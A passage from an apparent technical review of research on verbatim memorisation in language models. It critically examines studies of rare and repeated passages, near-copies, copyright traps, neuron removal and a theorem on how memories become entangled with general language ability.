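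|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 1B | 5.5% | 12B | 8.6% |
| OLMo1 | 1B | 10.6% | 7B | 15.7% |
| OpenLLaMA | 3B | 21.9% | 13B | 28.1% |
| OLMo2 | 7B | 45.6% | 32B | 48.1% |
| OLMo3 | 7B | 44.7% | 32B | 47.7% |

The paper suggests that larger models memorise free text with the help of its meaning, but its categories are too coarse to establish this because each consists of whole datasets. For Pythia, "free text" includes a collection of mathematics problems, and "structured" includes emails and the proceedings of the European Parliament. The categories also differ between model families, so the table is useful only for comparing sizes within a family. Even within a family, the change with size could come from particular datasets rather than from prose in general.

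In the noise experiment, structured text rose from about half of OLMo1-7B's memorised sequences to 91% under the strongest noise, as the model lost its ability to recite most of the rest. The proportions changed at most modestly in OLMo2-32B and both OLMo3 models. The paper's explanation is that more capable models use meaning to memorise free text, which makes their recall of it as robust as their recall of code. This is speculative, since the model families also differ in their training data and in how strongly a given amount of noise affects them.

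In Pythia-12B, the attention heads that mattered most for the multilingual parliamentary proceedings overlapped more than usual with those for code and mathematics. The paper suggests that the model memorised the non-English text by rote because it understood the text poorly, like the English speaker in Ghosh and colleagues' comparison who learns a German paragraph.

### Rebuilding the passage or retrieving a small stored part

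Huang and colleagues argue that a model partly recalls a passage and partly rebuilds it by ordinary language prediction. The control's correct guesses, the success of its own layers when they worked on copied states, and the recitations with frozen attention heads all support this. On the rival view, a small stored part is decisive, and ordinary prediction only supplies words that any competent model would have guessed.

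Experiments that stop recitation by changing only a few of a model's weights support the rival view. Stoehr and colleagues adjusted only the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients, which disrupted memorised passages more than adjusting all the weights and affected other text less. Adjusting a random 0.1% did not work. But Huang and colleagues later recovered many such passages with altered prompts, so the change had probably blocked access to the text without erasing it. Eichin and colleagues also stopped recitation in a trained model by intervening on a small set of weights, mostly in the lower attention and MLP layers.

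In *Detecting Memorization in Large Language Models*, Slonski (2024) found a signal of memorisation in the activations of Pythia-1B. Slonski collected famous speeches, Bible passages, nursery rhymes and other memorised texts, and paired each with a similar text that the model had not memorised. Small classifiers distinguished memorised tokens from the others with high accuracy from about layer 3 of 16. When Slonski subtracted the signal from the activations, the model's loss on the memorised texts rose to the level of its loss on the unmemorised texts, which hardly changed.

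One example is Martin Luther King's hope that his children would "one day live in a nation" where people would not judge them by their colour. Pythia-1B normally predicts "nation" with near certainty. After the intervention removed the signal, its top choices were "house" at 22%, "place" at 11% and "world" at 6%. Ordinary prediction still produced suitable nouns, but the model needed memory to choose "nation".

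The signal may show that the model recognises a text without containing the text itself. When Slonski put five memorised speeches before an unmemorised one, the classifiers rated the start of the new speech as more memorised, but the model's predictions barely changed. The signal alone is therefore not enough to produce a recitation. Removing it could stop the model from using information stored elsewhere, much as disabling Lasy and colleagues' trigger circuit would.

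The experiments are good evidence that a small part of the model can be necessary for recitation, but none shows that such a part is sufficient. The stored part may determine the words that are hard to predict from general knowledge of the language, while the rest of the network supplies the grammar and the more predictable words. That would fit both Slonski's results and Huang and colleagues'. If this is right, the control should predict far fewer tokens in shuffled text than in prose, because knowledge of the language is almost no help in predicting shuffled text. R should probably be lower for shuffled text too. Huang and colleagues could test both predictions by reporting their results for prose and shuffled sequences separately.

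## Are rare passages stored differently from heavily repeated ones?

Rare and heavily repeated passages seem to depend on much the same parts of a language model, but later training disturbs the rare ones less. The evidence comes mainly from one study of Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Many passages with few exact copies have near-copies elsewhere in the data, so it is hard to show that models memorise rare text at all.

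### Why learning may require memorising rare examples

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) gives a theoretical reason to expect a difference. The argument concerns classification, such as labelling photographs of birds. Each class contains many subpopulations, such as one species photographed in foliage. A few are common but most are rare, so a training set includes many of them just once.

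Some of these single examples are outliers, and memorising their labels is useless. Others come from subpopulations with a frequency of about 1 in n, where n is the number of training examples. Memorising their labels is useful because other examples from the same subpopulations are quite likely to come up. One example is not enough to tell the two cases apart, so an algorithm can't memorise the useful labels without memorising the useless ones too.

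Feldman proves a lower bound on the cost of not doing so:

excess error ≥ τ₁ × expected number of single examples that the trained model mislabels

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)^(n−1)] / E[α(1 − α)^(n−1)]

Excess error is the error beyond that of the best possible algorithm, and α is the frequency of a subpopulation. The ratio τ₁ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation that appeared exactly once in the training data.

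Feldman considers a case with n = 50,000 examples and 50,000 subpopulations, where the i-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to 1/i. τ₁ is about 0.47/n, or five times the frequency of the rarest subpopulation. About 17% of the examples are the only ones from their subpopulation. Failing to fit them adds about 7 percentage points to an algorithm's error rate. With ten classes, the best possible error rate is about 15%.

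*What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) tested the theory on images, and *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (Zheng and Jiang, 2022) was the first to test it on language tasks. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) says that both support the theory, but that memorising errors can do harm when many labels are wrong. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorising rare examples also helps a model handle new combinations of them.

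None of this shows that a language model needs to memorise rare text verbatim. If an obscure chemist's birthplace appears once in the training data, retaining it may help the model predict another text that mentions it. Retaining the exact sentence helps much less. Huang and colleagues also doubt that the theory applies, because the texts that language models reproduce verbatim are mostly neither rare nor noisy.

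### Memorisation after a single exposure

In a sample of sequences that Pythia-6.9B had memorised, Huang and colleagues found that 94% occurred at least once per five million training examples. They read the other 6% and sorted them into four types.

| Type | Share of the low-frequency sequences | How the model can produce the text |
|---|---|---|
| Template | 54% | The prompt usually supplies the parts that vary |
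| Variant | 21% | Other copies differ only in spacing, punctuation or wording |
| Pattern | 17% | The text counts upwards or repeats itself |
| Composition | 8% | The text combines common patterns by a rule that the prompt makes clear |

In some cases, the count had missed copies of the sequence because it included only exact matches. In others, a checkpoint from before the model trained on the sequence could already produce it. Huang and colleagues conclude that verbatim memorisation after one exposure is probably an illusion.

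They also tested this directly by taking checkpoints of the 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia models after 80,000 steps, putting a new sequence into the next batch, and continuing training for 200 steps. Recall peaked 25 to 100 steps after the exposure, probably because the optimiser carries part of each update into later ones. Even at the peak, with 128 sequences per batch, the larger model continued the original web pages correctly for only about 12 tokens. For shuffled pages, the figure was about 5 tokens for both models at every batch size.

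Larger batches reduced recall of the original pages. Each update averages over the batch, so one sequence has an eighth as much influence in a batch of 1,024, the size used to train Pythia, as in a batch of 128. A single exposure can still leave a trace, though one too weak for the model to recite the text. Tan and colleagues' adapters, for instance, stored a few bits of an identifier that appeared once in the data, although they were trained on it three times.

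Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, reach a different conclusion. They examined sequences that appeared only once in the training data of Pythia-1B or Amber-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. To exclude simple patterns, they kept only sequences that a file compressor could shrink by less than 20%. They gave each model 32 tokens and counted the edits needed to turn its output into the 64 tokens that actually followed.

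The models had not memorised the vast majority of these sequences. For some, however, the number of edits rose and fell between checkpoints with no overall trend, although the sequence never appeared again. Steady forgetting would have made the number climb. Some sequences needed more than 50 edits at step 10,000 but fewer than 10 at some point in the next 10,000 steps. Duan and colleagues call these sequences latent memories because they think the weights hold the sequence even at checkpoints where the model can't produce it.

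Latent sequences could be recovered by adding a little random noise to every weight, repeating this 200 times, and keeping the output closest to the true text. This method did not recover sequences that the model had never memorised, or ones that came later in the training data. Drawing 200 different continuations from the unaltered model did not recover the latent sequences, though the model's loss on them was unusually low.

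The examples in the paper look much like Huang and colleagues' templates and variants. One is an automatic reply from a chat channel for the Ubuntu operating system, telling users in Spanish that most channels use English. Another is a blog's disclaimer advising readers to check product claims with the manufacturer. Text of this kind recurs with small changes. Duan and colleagues removed sequences that shared a run of 30 or more tokens with another training example, but a 64-token copy with two well-placed changes shares no run that long with the original.

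The noise experiment is inconclusive because a model that has only partly learned a template might also produce it after a small perturbation. A fairer comparison would use unseen texts with just as many near-copies in the training data. The checkpoints also cover less than a quarter of Pythia's training, so the sequences may not have stayed memorised until the end. In the *Hubble* experiments, texts inserted only during the first quarter of training did not stay memorised.

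For arbitrary text, then, Huang and colleagues' conclusion is better supported, at least for models of this size. But Duan and colleagues add another reason not to treat a model's failure to reproduce a passage once as proof that it has forgotten the passage.

### Near-copies and the true number of exposures

A passage that occurs only once in its exact form can still be reinforced many times by near-copies. *Mosaic Memory* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2024) measured this with copyright traps, which are synthetic sequences that an author hides in a work to find out later whether a model was trained on it. The researchers used another language model to write 100 traps of 100 tokens each, inserted each trap ten times into a different public-domain book, and fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model for one pass over the books. In some runs, the ten insertions were identical. In others, nine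 of the ten had some tokens replaced.

They then measured how well the model's loss separated traps it had trained on from new ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A single insertion scored 0.59 and ten identical insertions scored 0.90. Replacing four tokens in each altered copy lowered the score only to 0.87, which preserved about 90% of the gain from exact repetition. Replacing 32 lowered it to 0.68. Plausible replacement words preserved more of the effect than arbitrary ones.

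These scores measure whether a trap leaves a detectable trace, and a model might need more exact copies before it could recite the trap. But the effect is large enough to make counts of exact duplicates unreliable. Shilov and colleagues found that almost 30% of duplicated sequences in the Pile had at least one near-copy, differing in no more than four tokens. About 10% had as many near-copies as exact ones, so including near-copies doubles their number of occurrences.

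The researchers later published the work in a journal as *The mosaic memory of large language models*. Imperial College London's *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards* (2026) reports that copies with 10% of their content changed had 60–80% of the effect of exact copies, and that even copies with half their content changed had some effect. The deletion experiment by Liu and colleagues also suggested this.

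Near-copies also make it harder to compare natural and synthetic sequences fairly. Researchers know how often a model trained on a planted random string, because it has no near-copies unless they add them. For a natural passage, the number of exact copies is only a minimum, so a study that matches the two by exact copies may give the natural passage many more effective exposures.

### Recitation, reconstruction and recollection

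Prashanth and colleagues use exact duplicate counts to help sort the sequences that can be extracted from Pythia models into three categories. They class a sequence with at least six duplicates as recitation. A sequence with fewer is reconstruction if it simply repeats itself or counts upwards, and recollection otherwise.

The cutoff is six duplicates because the relationship between loss and memorisation changes there. Among sequences with few duplicates, memorised ones have a much lower loss than unmemorised ones, and the difference is greatest at six. Among heavily duplicated sequences, this difference almost disappears, so a low loss no longer indicates which sequences the model has memorised.

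Recitation accounts for most memorised sequences at every model size, but recollection grows fastest, from 4.49% of memorised sequences in the 70-million-parameter model to 11.34% in the 12-billion-parameter model. Its share also grew during training. Repeated exposure to the most duplicated texts alone would have increased recitation instead.

Prashanth and colleagues also trained simple statistical models to predict which sequences Pythia memorises. A separate model for each of the three categories predicted memorisation better than a single model for all sequences. Recitation was more likely when the loss on the prompt was low, and recollection was less likely when the tokens were rare. The categories therefore differ in what predicts memorisation, though this does not show that the network stores them differently.

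Much of the recollected prose is legal or liturgical, so it raises the same doubt as Duan and colleagues' examples. Prashanth and colleagues suggest that the model memorises small differences between versions of a text, such as two translations of a Bible verse. If so, most of the passage is common even though its exact wording is rare.

One of their results seems to count against this. Among candidates for recollection, sequences with more close textual matches were no more likely to be memorised, and sometimes less likely. But they identified matches by comparing prompts, so a match can continue differently from the original, and competing continuations make exact recall harder.

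### How other training affects memorised passages

Eichin and colleagues asked why some passages need many copies while others need only a few. They split the effect of a training update on a passage into three factors:

change in loss = −(sensitivity × update size × alignment)

Sensitivity is how strongly the loss on the passage responds to changes in the weights, and update size is how far the update moves them. Alignment is the cosine of the angle between the update and the direction that would reduce the loss fastest. It is 1 for an update in that direction, 0 for one with no effect, and −1 for one in the opposite direction. With a sensitivity of 2, an update size of 0.01 and an alignment of 0.3, the loss falls by 2 × 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.006.

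The same formula applies separately to each source of an update, including the passage itself (when it is in the batch), the rest of the batch, and weight decay.

The researchers used four groups of 32 passages for each model, with between 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They called a passage recited if the model had memorised it and it had more than five copies, and recollected if it had up to five. The other two groups had similar numbers of copies, but the model had not memorised them. The approximate results for Pythia-1B after the early part of training were:

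| Group | Copies | Alignment with the passage's own update | Alignment with updates from other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recited | more than 5 | 0.3 to 0.4 | negative, and falling |
| Recollected | up to 5 | 0.25 | near zero |
| Not memorised | more than 5 | 0.18 | near zero |
| Not memorised | up to 5 | 0.18 | near zero |

Even the weight update from training on a passage is far from perfectly aligned with that passage, partly because the optimiser rescales the change to each weight according to recent gradients.

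In the first 128 steps, updates from other text lowered the loss on recited passages, probably because the model was still learning what all text has in common. From about step 256, updates from other text and weight decay both began to raise it. Eichin and colleagues conclude that the rest of training constantly overwrites recited passages, so the model needs further copies to restore them. Recollected passages lie in directions that other updates barely affect, so they survive with few copies.

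The simulated updates behind these measurements are approximate because the Pythia project did not save the optimiser's state with its checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the researchers took 1,024 sequences from the end of the training data, added the passages they were studying, and computed one update. They estimated part of the optimiser's state and left out momentum, the part that carries over earlier updates, and either choice could bias the results.

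Repetition itself could also explain the negative alignment. If a passage's copies pull the weights one way and the rest of the data pulls them back, training will settle where the two roughly balance. Any batch without a copy will then push the model away from the passage, however it is stored. The duplicated passages that the model had not memorised show no such effect, which counts against this explanation. But they may have had fewer copies than the memorised ones, and the model had less memory of them to lose.

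The rare passages that the model failed to memorise were as free of interference as those it memorised, so a lack of interference cannot by itself explain memorisation. Recollected passages differ in that their own updates reduce their loss more effectively. Near-copies may contribute to this. A batch of 1,024 sequences is unlikely to include a near-copy of any particular passage, but it may well include other legal or religious text that supports the same wording.

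The three factors contain some information about memorisation that the loss does not. After 10,000 steps, a simple classifier using only the loss told memorised from unmemorised passages with 84% accuracy in Pythia-1B. Adding the factors raised this to 91%. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 77% to 88%. These percentages are imprecise because there were only 128 passages per model.

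The contrast between rare and repeated text may be weaker in large models. Eichin and colleagues found that training on other data and weight decay caused less forgetting in the lower layers of larger models, and in the largest ones weight decay slightly helped memorisation. No one has repeated these measurements on today's leading models, which are far larger than any Pythia model.

### Which parts rare and repeated passages depend on

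Memorisation was concentrated in the lower layers for both recited and recollected passages. Among component types, alignment was strongest in the MLP layers for both kinds, at about twice the level of the unmemorised groups. For recollected passages, the input embeddings mattered about as much as the MLP layers. The two kinds differed most clearly in layers 0 to 3 of Pythia-1B's 16, where other training degraded memorisation of recited passages much more than of recollected ones.

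Eichin and colleagues tested whether recall depends on the weights they had identified. They ranked all the weights by how much each had helped reduce the loss on the 64 memorised passages, then set the top-ranked ones to zero. To stop nearly all recitation, they had to remove 0.02% of the weights when using rankings from the first 2,000 steps of Pythia-1B's training, but only 0.002%, or fewer than 20,000 weights, when using rankings from later in training. Removing these smaller sets raised the loss on unmemorised passages by less than 0.1.

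They excluded the embeddings from this ranking. The embeddings had changed most during training, but removing weights there stopped recitation only when it also ruined the model's other predictions. A large change in one part of a model during training therefore doesn't prove that the part stores the passage.

Most of the weights the researchers removed were in attention layers, even though alignment was strongest in the MLP layers. They therefore disabled whole attention heads, one at a time. In Pythia-1B, disabling the first head of the first layer left only 5 of 32 recited passages and 1 of 32 recollected passages extractable. Both kinds depended on the same head, and the difference between 5 and 1 could easily be due to chance.

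The head probably has other functions, since disabling it also raised the loss on unmemorised passages by about 0.25. If the loss is in natural-log units, as is usual, the typical probability of the correct next token fell by about a fifth. Exact recitation is sensitive to small errors, so general damage of this size may explain part of the result. The effect resembles Stoehr and colleagues' finding about a head in GPT-Neo that attends to rare tokens. Like that head, this one may help to identify passages without storing them.

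In models with 1.4 billion parameters or more, the researchers found no single head with this effect, though they searched only the three most relevant attention layers. They suggest that larger models spread the mechanism over several heads. In the smaller models, updates for one recited passage tended to help other recited passages throughout training, at first largely through attention heads in the lower layers. This also suggests that recited passages share a mechanism.

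The ablations cannot show whether rare and repeated passages are stored separately, because the researchers ranked the weights using both groups together and tested the effect on the same 64 passages. It would be more informative to rank the weights on recited passages alone and check whether the model can still reproduce recollected ones after the ablation. Testing on passages not used in the ranking would show whether the removed weights stored particular texts or supported recitation in general.

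The memorisation labels are also uncertain. When Eichin and colleagues reran the extraction test, 10–20% of the passages on the published list of memorised sequences failed it. They attribute this to small numerical differences between computers, since most of the tokens were still correct.

### Passages made of uncommon words

"Rare" has a different meaning in Zhang and Emami (2026), in *Memory Dial*, where it describes passages made of uncommon tokens, however often the passage itself occurs. Their method trains several copies of a model that differ only in how strongly training rewards confident predictions:

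training loss = (1 − α) × ordinary loss + α × sharpened loss

The sharpened loss exaggerates the differences between the model's raw scores by dividing them by 0.1 before converting them to probabilities. When α is 0, training is normal. Raising α makes the model memorise more of the repeated training examples but barely changes its accuracy on unseen examples.

The researchers divided training passages into three equal groups by the average frequency of their tokens. They gave GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) the first 32 tokens of each passage and measured its loss on the next 16.

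| Tokens in the passage | Loss with α = 0 | Loss with α = 0.8 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 32.4 | 27.2 | 5.2 |
| Intermediate | 31.9 | 26.6 | 5.3 |
| Uncommon | 36.8 | 29.7 | 7.1 |

Zhang and Emami conclude that passages made of common tokens are easier to memorise. The table doesn't establish this, because uncommon words are harder to predict whether or not a model has memorised the passage. The comparison would need unseen passages from the same three groups as a baseline. The intermediate group also had a lower loss than the common one, which would not happen if loss simply fell as token frequency rose.

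Passages of uncommon words improved the most, which fits Morris and colleagues' finding that models store the most bits about texts with the rarest words. Uncommon words in the prompt may help recall by identifying the passage, as they seem to in Stoehr and colleagues' experiments, but those in the continuation may hinder it because the model's general knowledge of language is little help in predicting them. Zhang and Emami averaged token frequency over the whole passage, so their results cannot separate the two effects.

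They also tested passages that occurred exactly once in the training data, which are rare in the usual sense. The average loss on these passages, which is on a different scale from the table, fell from 3.42 to 2.94 as α rose from 0 to 0.6. Without a comparison to unseen text, it is unclear how much of this drop was due to memorisation.

### Do rare passages resemble canaries?

If other training barely changes the weights that a rare passage depends on, removing the passage should do little harm to the model's other abilities. Researchers have similarly found canaries, which are random strings planted in the training data, easier to remove than natural text. Rare natural passages may therefore have more in common with canaries than with a heavily repeated licence or prayer. This is an inference, because Eichin and colleagues tested no random strings and discarded passages with more than five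 digits.

Some evidence goes against the idea that random strings lie in directions that other training leaves alone. In Orhan's study, GPT-J lost the ability to recite random words and strings within about ten updates of further training, but it kept some recall of ordinary sentences for much longer. If random strings did lie in such directions, they should have lasted at least as long as the sentences. Canaries also tend to be repeated many times, so in that respect they are more like recited passages than recollected ones.

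How researchers select passages may explain part of the conflict. Recollected passages are by definition rare ones that the model can still reproduce at the end of training, whereas Orhan tracked every string the model was trained on, including those it soon forgot. The few random strings that a model retains after little repetition might be as unaffected by other training as recollected prose.

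## Does removing natural text damage a model more than removing random strings?

In the most direct comparison so far, *Memorization Sinks* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2025) found that removing memorised stories damaged a small language model more than removing memorised random strings did. The paper concludes that a model's memory of natural text is entangled with its general language ability. However, it measured the damage on stories much like the ones removed, and this similarity could explain the result.

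### Repeated stories and random strings

Ghosal and colleagues trained two models from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of very short stories in simple English. For one model, they repeated 100 of the stories 128 times each. For the other, they attached strings of random tokens to 100 stories and repeated each combined text 128 times. Both models also trained on 20,000 stories that appeared only once, for a total of about 16 million tokens. The models were similar in design to GPT-2 Medium, with 24 layers and about 344 million parameters.

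The TinyStories are natural text only in that they have the regularities of language. Language models wrote them, using words a small child would know.

After training, the team looked for the neurons responsible for the repeated sequences and switched them off. They used two methods from a benchmark by Chang, Thomason and Jia, both of which score individual neurons in the MLP layers.

The first method, pruning, gives each neuron a mask, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the neuron's output. A separate round of training then adjusts only the masks, so as to keep the loss on a memorised sequence low while using as few neurons as possible:

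mask objective = loss on the memorised sequence + λ × sum of the masks

A larger λ pushes more of the masks to zero. The neurons whose masks stay high are the ones that recall seems to need.

The other method, integrated gradients, estimates how much each neuron adds to the prediction of a memorised token. If the neuron's activation is a and the model gives the token a probability P, then:

score = a × average of ∂P/∂a as the activation rises from 0 to a

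Ghosal and colleagues took this average over 16 steps. The gradient at a alone would be misleading, because when a model is almost certain of a token, slightly changing the activation makes no difference to P, even if the neuron is essential.

With either method, the team ranked the neurons in each layer by score and switched off the same proportion in every layer. They then calculated two scores:

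sequence forgetting = loss on the repeated sequences after removal − loss before removal

model degradation = validation loss before removal − validation loss after removal

Validation loss is the model's loss on TinyStories text it did not train on. Higher is better for both sequence forgetting and model degradation, so a removal that harms the model has a negative degradation score. For example, if removal raises the loss on the repeated stories from 0.1 to 2.1 and the validation loss from 1.5 to 1.8, sequence forgetting is 2.0 and model degradation is −0.3.

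Pruning and integrated gradients both raised the loss on the memorised sequences in both models, so they found neurons that recall depends on. Pruning also damaged both models, and it did more damage when the memorised sequences were plain stories. Integrated gradients generally did less damage than pruning, but its results differed more sharply between the two kinds of sequence. It was very effective at removing the random strings and much less effective at removing the stories. The paper plots these trade-offs as curves but doesn't give the values.

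An earlier version of the work, *Disentangling Sequence Memorization and General Capability in Large Language Models*, concludes that training isolates memorised sequences in particular neurons only when they are highly atypical. This fits the view of Huang and colleagues that models rebuild memorised passages from general language features, which would make it hard to remove the passages from a model without harming its general language ability.

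Ghosal and colleagues also point out that the loss on the repeated stories fell at the same time as the validation loss, which they take as a sign that memorising and learning the language are closely linked. This is weak evidence, because the repeated sequences are stories too, so a model that is learning to predict stories will improve on both. A loss curve for the random strings would have been a useful comparison, but the paper shows only the one for stories.

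### The theorem about separated and entangled solutions

To explain why training might entangle the two, Ghosal and colleagues analyse a much simpler model. It has two layers of weights with nothing nonlinear between them, so the layers act as a single matrix W:

f(x) = W_proj W_fc x = W x

The input x lists a sequence's meaning features, which other texts share, and its identifying features, which single out that sequence. The training data consist of ordinary examples that each appear once and one example that appears many times. W* is the smallest-norm matrix that fits the ordinary examples (the norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries). Δ is the correction that the repeated example needs, which is its target minus the output of W* for that example.

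The model could store this correction in two ways. The separated solution adds a term that responds only to the identifying features, i:

W_separated = W* + Δ iᵀ

An engineer could delete the added term without changing the output for any other example. The entangled solution instead spreads the correction over the directions W* already uses and adds one new direction.

The theorem states that gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, does not converge to the separated solution. Its main assumptions are:

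- The identifying features of the repeated example have length 1 and are at right angles to those of every other example.
- W* relies only on meaning features and acts along R directions, where R is at least 3.
- W* acts only weakly along each direction, with every singular value (its strength in that direction) below 1/(2R).
- Δ is longer than 1 and at right angles to every output that W* can produce.
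- Training starts with the second layer at zero and the first layer's rows at right angles to each other and equal in length.

Under the last assumption, a 2023 result by Varre and colleagues applies. Of all the matrices that fit the training data, gradient flow ends at the one with the smallest norm. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) reports the same tendency in two-layer linear networks whose starting weights are extremely small. The proof then only has to compare the norms of the two solutions:

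‖W_separated‖² = ‖W*‖² + ‖Δ‖²

‖W_entangled‖² ≤ ‖W*‖² + 2‖Δ‖²/R

If W* uses ten directions, the entangled solution adds at most a fifth as much to the squared norm, because squaring makes one large change count for more than many small ones with the same sum. A single change of 1 adds 1 to the sum of squares, whereas ten changes of 0.1 add 0.1 in total.

### An example with two features

Suppose a model's output is w₁m + w₂i, where m is a meaning feature and i is an identifying feature. Both weights are zero until the model trains on a repeated story with m = 2, i = 1 and a target output of 1. Many pairs of weights give the right output. The separated solution is (0, 1), which has a squared norm of 1. *Convergence and Implicit Bias of Gradient Flow on Overparametrized Linear Networks* (2021) gives a general formula for the solution with the smallest norm, which in this case is:

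(w₁, w₂) = (2, 1) / (2² + 1²) = (0.4, 0.2)

The squared norm is now 0.2, and the meaning feature supplies 0.8 of the output. Setting w₂ to zero would therefore leave most of the memory in place. Removing the rest would require changing w₁, which would also affect every other text with that meaning feature.

A random string has no meaning feature, so m = 0 and i = 1. The smallest solution is then (0, 1), and setting w₂ to zero removes the memory completely. Ghosal and colleagues found this pattern in their experiment.

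The pattern changes once ordinary text determines the meaning weight. Suppose the training data also include an ordinary story with m = 2, i = 0 and a target of 0.6. To fit it, w₁ has to be 0.3. That weight then contributes 0.6 to the output for the repeated story, and w₂ has to supply the remaining 0.4. The correction is now entirely in the identifying weight, although the repeated story's features have not changed.

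The same is true with any number of features. The solution with the smallest norm is:

W = W* + Δ qᵀ / ‖q‖²

q is the part of the repeated example's features that no combination of the ordinary examples can reproduce. If the ordinary examples together cover all the meaning features, q contains only identifying features, and gradient flow ends at the separated solution that the theorem rules out. The theorem therefore needs a further condition. Its formal statement requires the repeated sequence to be "natural", but the paper never defines the word.

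Ghosal and colleagues' proof has a gap because they assume that a low-norm entangled solution exists without constructing one. A matrix that fits every ordinary example exactly must agree with W* along all the directions W* uses, so it cannot shift those directions to store something else.

Real language models do not fit ordinary text exactly, so memorised stories may still change the weights that other text relies on. In the two-feature example, each update from the repeated story moves w₁ twice as far as w₂, whatever the final solution is. This makes entanglement plausible in a real model, though the theorem does not prove it.

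The bias towards a small norm also depends on the details of the network. *Convergence and Implicit Bias of Gradient Flow on Overparametrized Linear Networks* shows that the starting weights control how close training gets to the solution with the smallest norm. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* reports that in diagonal linear networks, small starting weights lead training towards the smallest sum of absolute weights instead. With only the repeated story to fit, minimising that sum would give (0.5, 0), which puts the whole memory in the meaning weight. For a story with m = 0.5, it would give (0, 1), where the memory is fully separated. It isn't clear which of these cases a transformer resembles.

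### Entanglement or similarity?

Ghosal and colleagues measured damage on unseen TinyStories, which resemble the repeated stories far more than they resemble random tokens. Removing a neuron that helps to predict a typical opening in a repeated story will also hurt prediction of the same opening in an unseen one, whereas removing a neuron that responds only to runs of random tokens will not affect the validation loss, because the validation stories contain no such runs. Removing stories would therefore look more harmful even if the model stored both kinds of sequence in the same way, in neurons shared only with similar text. This effect is probably stronger for TinyStories than it would be for a page of a novel in a large web corpus, because TinyStories are unusually alike.

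A better test would measure the damage on several kinds of text. Researchers could train a model on stories and computer code, repeat some of each, and check its predictions of both after every removal. If each removal harmed only predictions of the same kind of text, similarity would be enough to explain the damage. If either removal harmed both, the memories would depend on something more general. The test should also include new random strings, because Speicher and colleagues' guessing phase shows that a model learns something general about those too, namely which tokens they use.

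The distinction makes little difference to an engineer who wants a model to forget one story and keep writing others, since the damage is the same either way. But it matters for the claim that natural text, unlike random strings, depends on general language ability.

The forgetting score uses only the repeated sequences, so similarity on the validation set does not directly explain why integrated gradients were less effective at removing the stories. But the score isn't comparable between stories and random strings. Suppose a model predicts an unseen story at 3 bits a token. Once its loss on a memorised story rises from nearly zero to 3 bits, the model has forgotten the story, and any further rise is damage. For random tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, the loss can rise to 15.6 bits before the string is forgotten. An increase of 3 bits would therefore erase a story but only about a fifth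 of a random string. The forgetting score would be fairer if it were divided by the gap between the model's loss before removal and the loss of a model that never trained on the sequence.

The paper also does not specify how long the random strings are, or whether their score includes the stories they were attached to. Suppose each sequence has a 200-token story and 50 random tokens. The random tokens would be a fifth of the sequence, but at the rates above they would contribute 780 of its 1,380 bits, more than half of an average over all the tokens. The attached stories were repeated 128 times as well, so the model presumably memorised them. If the removal also erased those stories with little damage to the model, that would count against the paper's conclusion.

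Repeating the stories and the random strings equally often does not guarantee that the models memorised them equally well. The loss on the repeated stories fell close to zero, but the paper does not report how well the other model had learned the random strings before the removal. A weakly memorised string would be easier to disrupt. However, a fully memorised random string takes about five times as many bits as prose of the same length, so it is notable that the strings were easier to remove.

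Some of the damage may come from losing what the repeated stories taught the model about stories in general. Ghosal and colleagues found that a model trained with the repeated stories had a lower validation loss than one trained without them, and switching off the neurons that those stories trained could undo part of this benefit. To separate this effect from other damage, they would need to compare the model after removal with one that never saw the stories. They plot such a model in a later experiment, which tests a training method designed to keep memorised text in its own neurons.

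### What switching off neurons can show

A memory may share neurons with other abilities and still be separately removable. In the associative memories that Nichani and colleagues describe, subtracting one pair's term from the matrix removes that pair without changing the others, but switching off a neuron deletes part of every pair. Damage from switching off neurons therefore shows only that the neurons have several uses. A more precise edit to the weights might remove a story with much less harm.

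The two methods also find neurons that matter for more than one memorised sequence. *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025) notes that in the benchmark by Chang and colleagues, removing the neurons located for one sequence often disturbed the model's memory of others. Both methods rank only MLP neurons, so the experiment cannot show whether attention heads are more closely tied to stories than to random strings.

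Ghosal and colleagues' experiment was small, and the amount of repetition was extreme. Repeated sequences made up 12,800 of the 32,800 sequences that each model trained on, or 39%, whereas the inserted texts made up at most 0.08% of the data for Wei and colleagues' *Hubble* models. Ghosal and colleagues' model also had more than 20 parameters for every training token, while the larger model in the longer *Hubble* runs had one parameter for about every 60 tokens.

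This difference could affect the result in either direction. Removing the stories caused damage even though the model had plenty of spare capacity to store them separately. A model with less room might have to share more neurons between memorised text and everything else, so removal could do more damage. But when repeated text is a tiny part of the training data, it has less influence on the features the model uses for everything else, so removal could do less damage.

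### Early evidence for separate storage

Ghosal and colleagues compare their random strings to wrong labels in classification, such as "lorry" on a picture of a cat. No general rule produces a wrong label, so a model can reproduce it only by memorising it. Researchers have studied this kind of memorisation, mostly in image classifiers, for longer than they have studied planted strings.

Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, showed that networks learn real data and noise differently. They trained a network 100 times from different random starts, each time for a single pass over the data. The network consistently got some real images right and others wrong, but when random noise replaced the images, every example was about equally hard. Networks also learned simple patterns before they memorised exceptions, and techniques such as dropout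 could hinder memorisation of noise without worsening predictions on new images.

These results encouraged the idea that general patterns and memorised exceptions are separate inside a network. Arpit and colleagues suggested that a larger network can fit noisy examples without interfering with learning the real data. But their experiments examined how networks learn and did not look for where they store what they learn. One of their results is also evidence against this separation. When they kept the real images and randomised only the labels, some examples were still easier to learn than others, which suggests that the network used patterns shared by the images even to memorise arbitrary labels.

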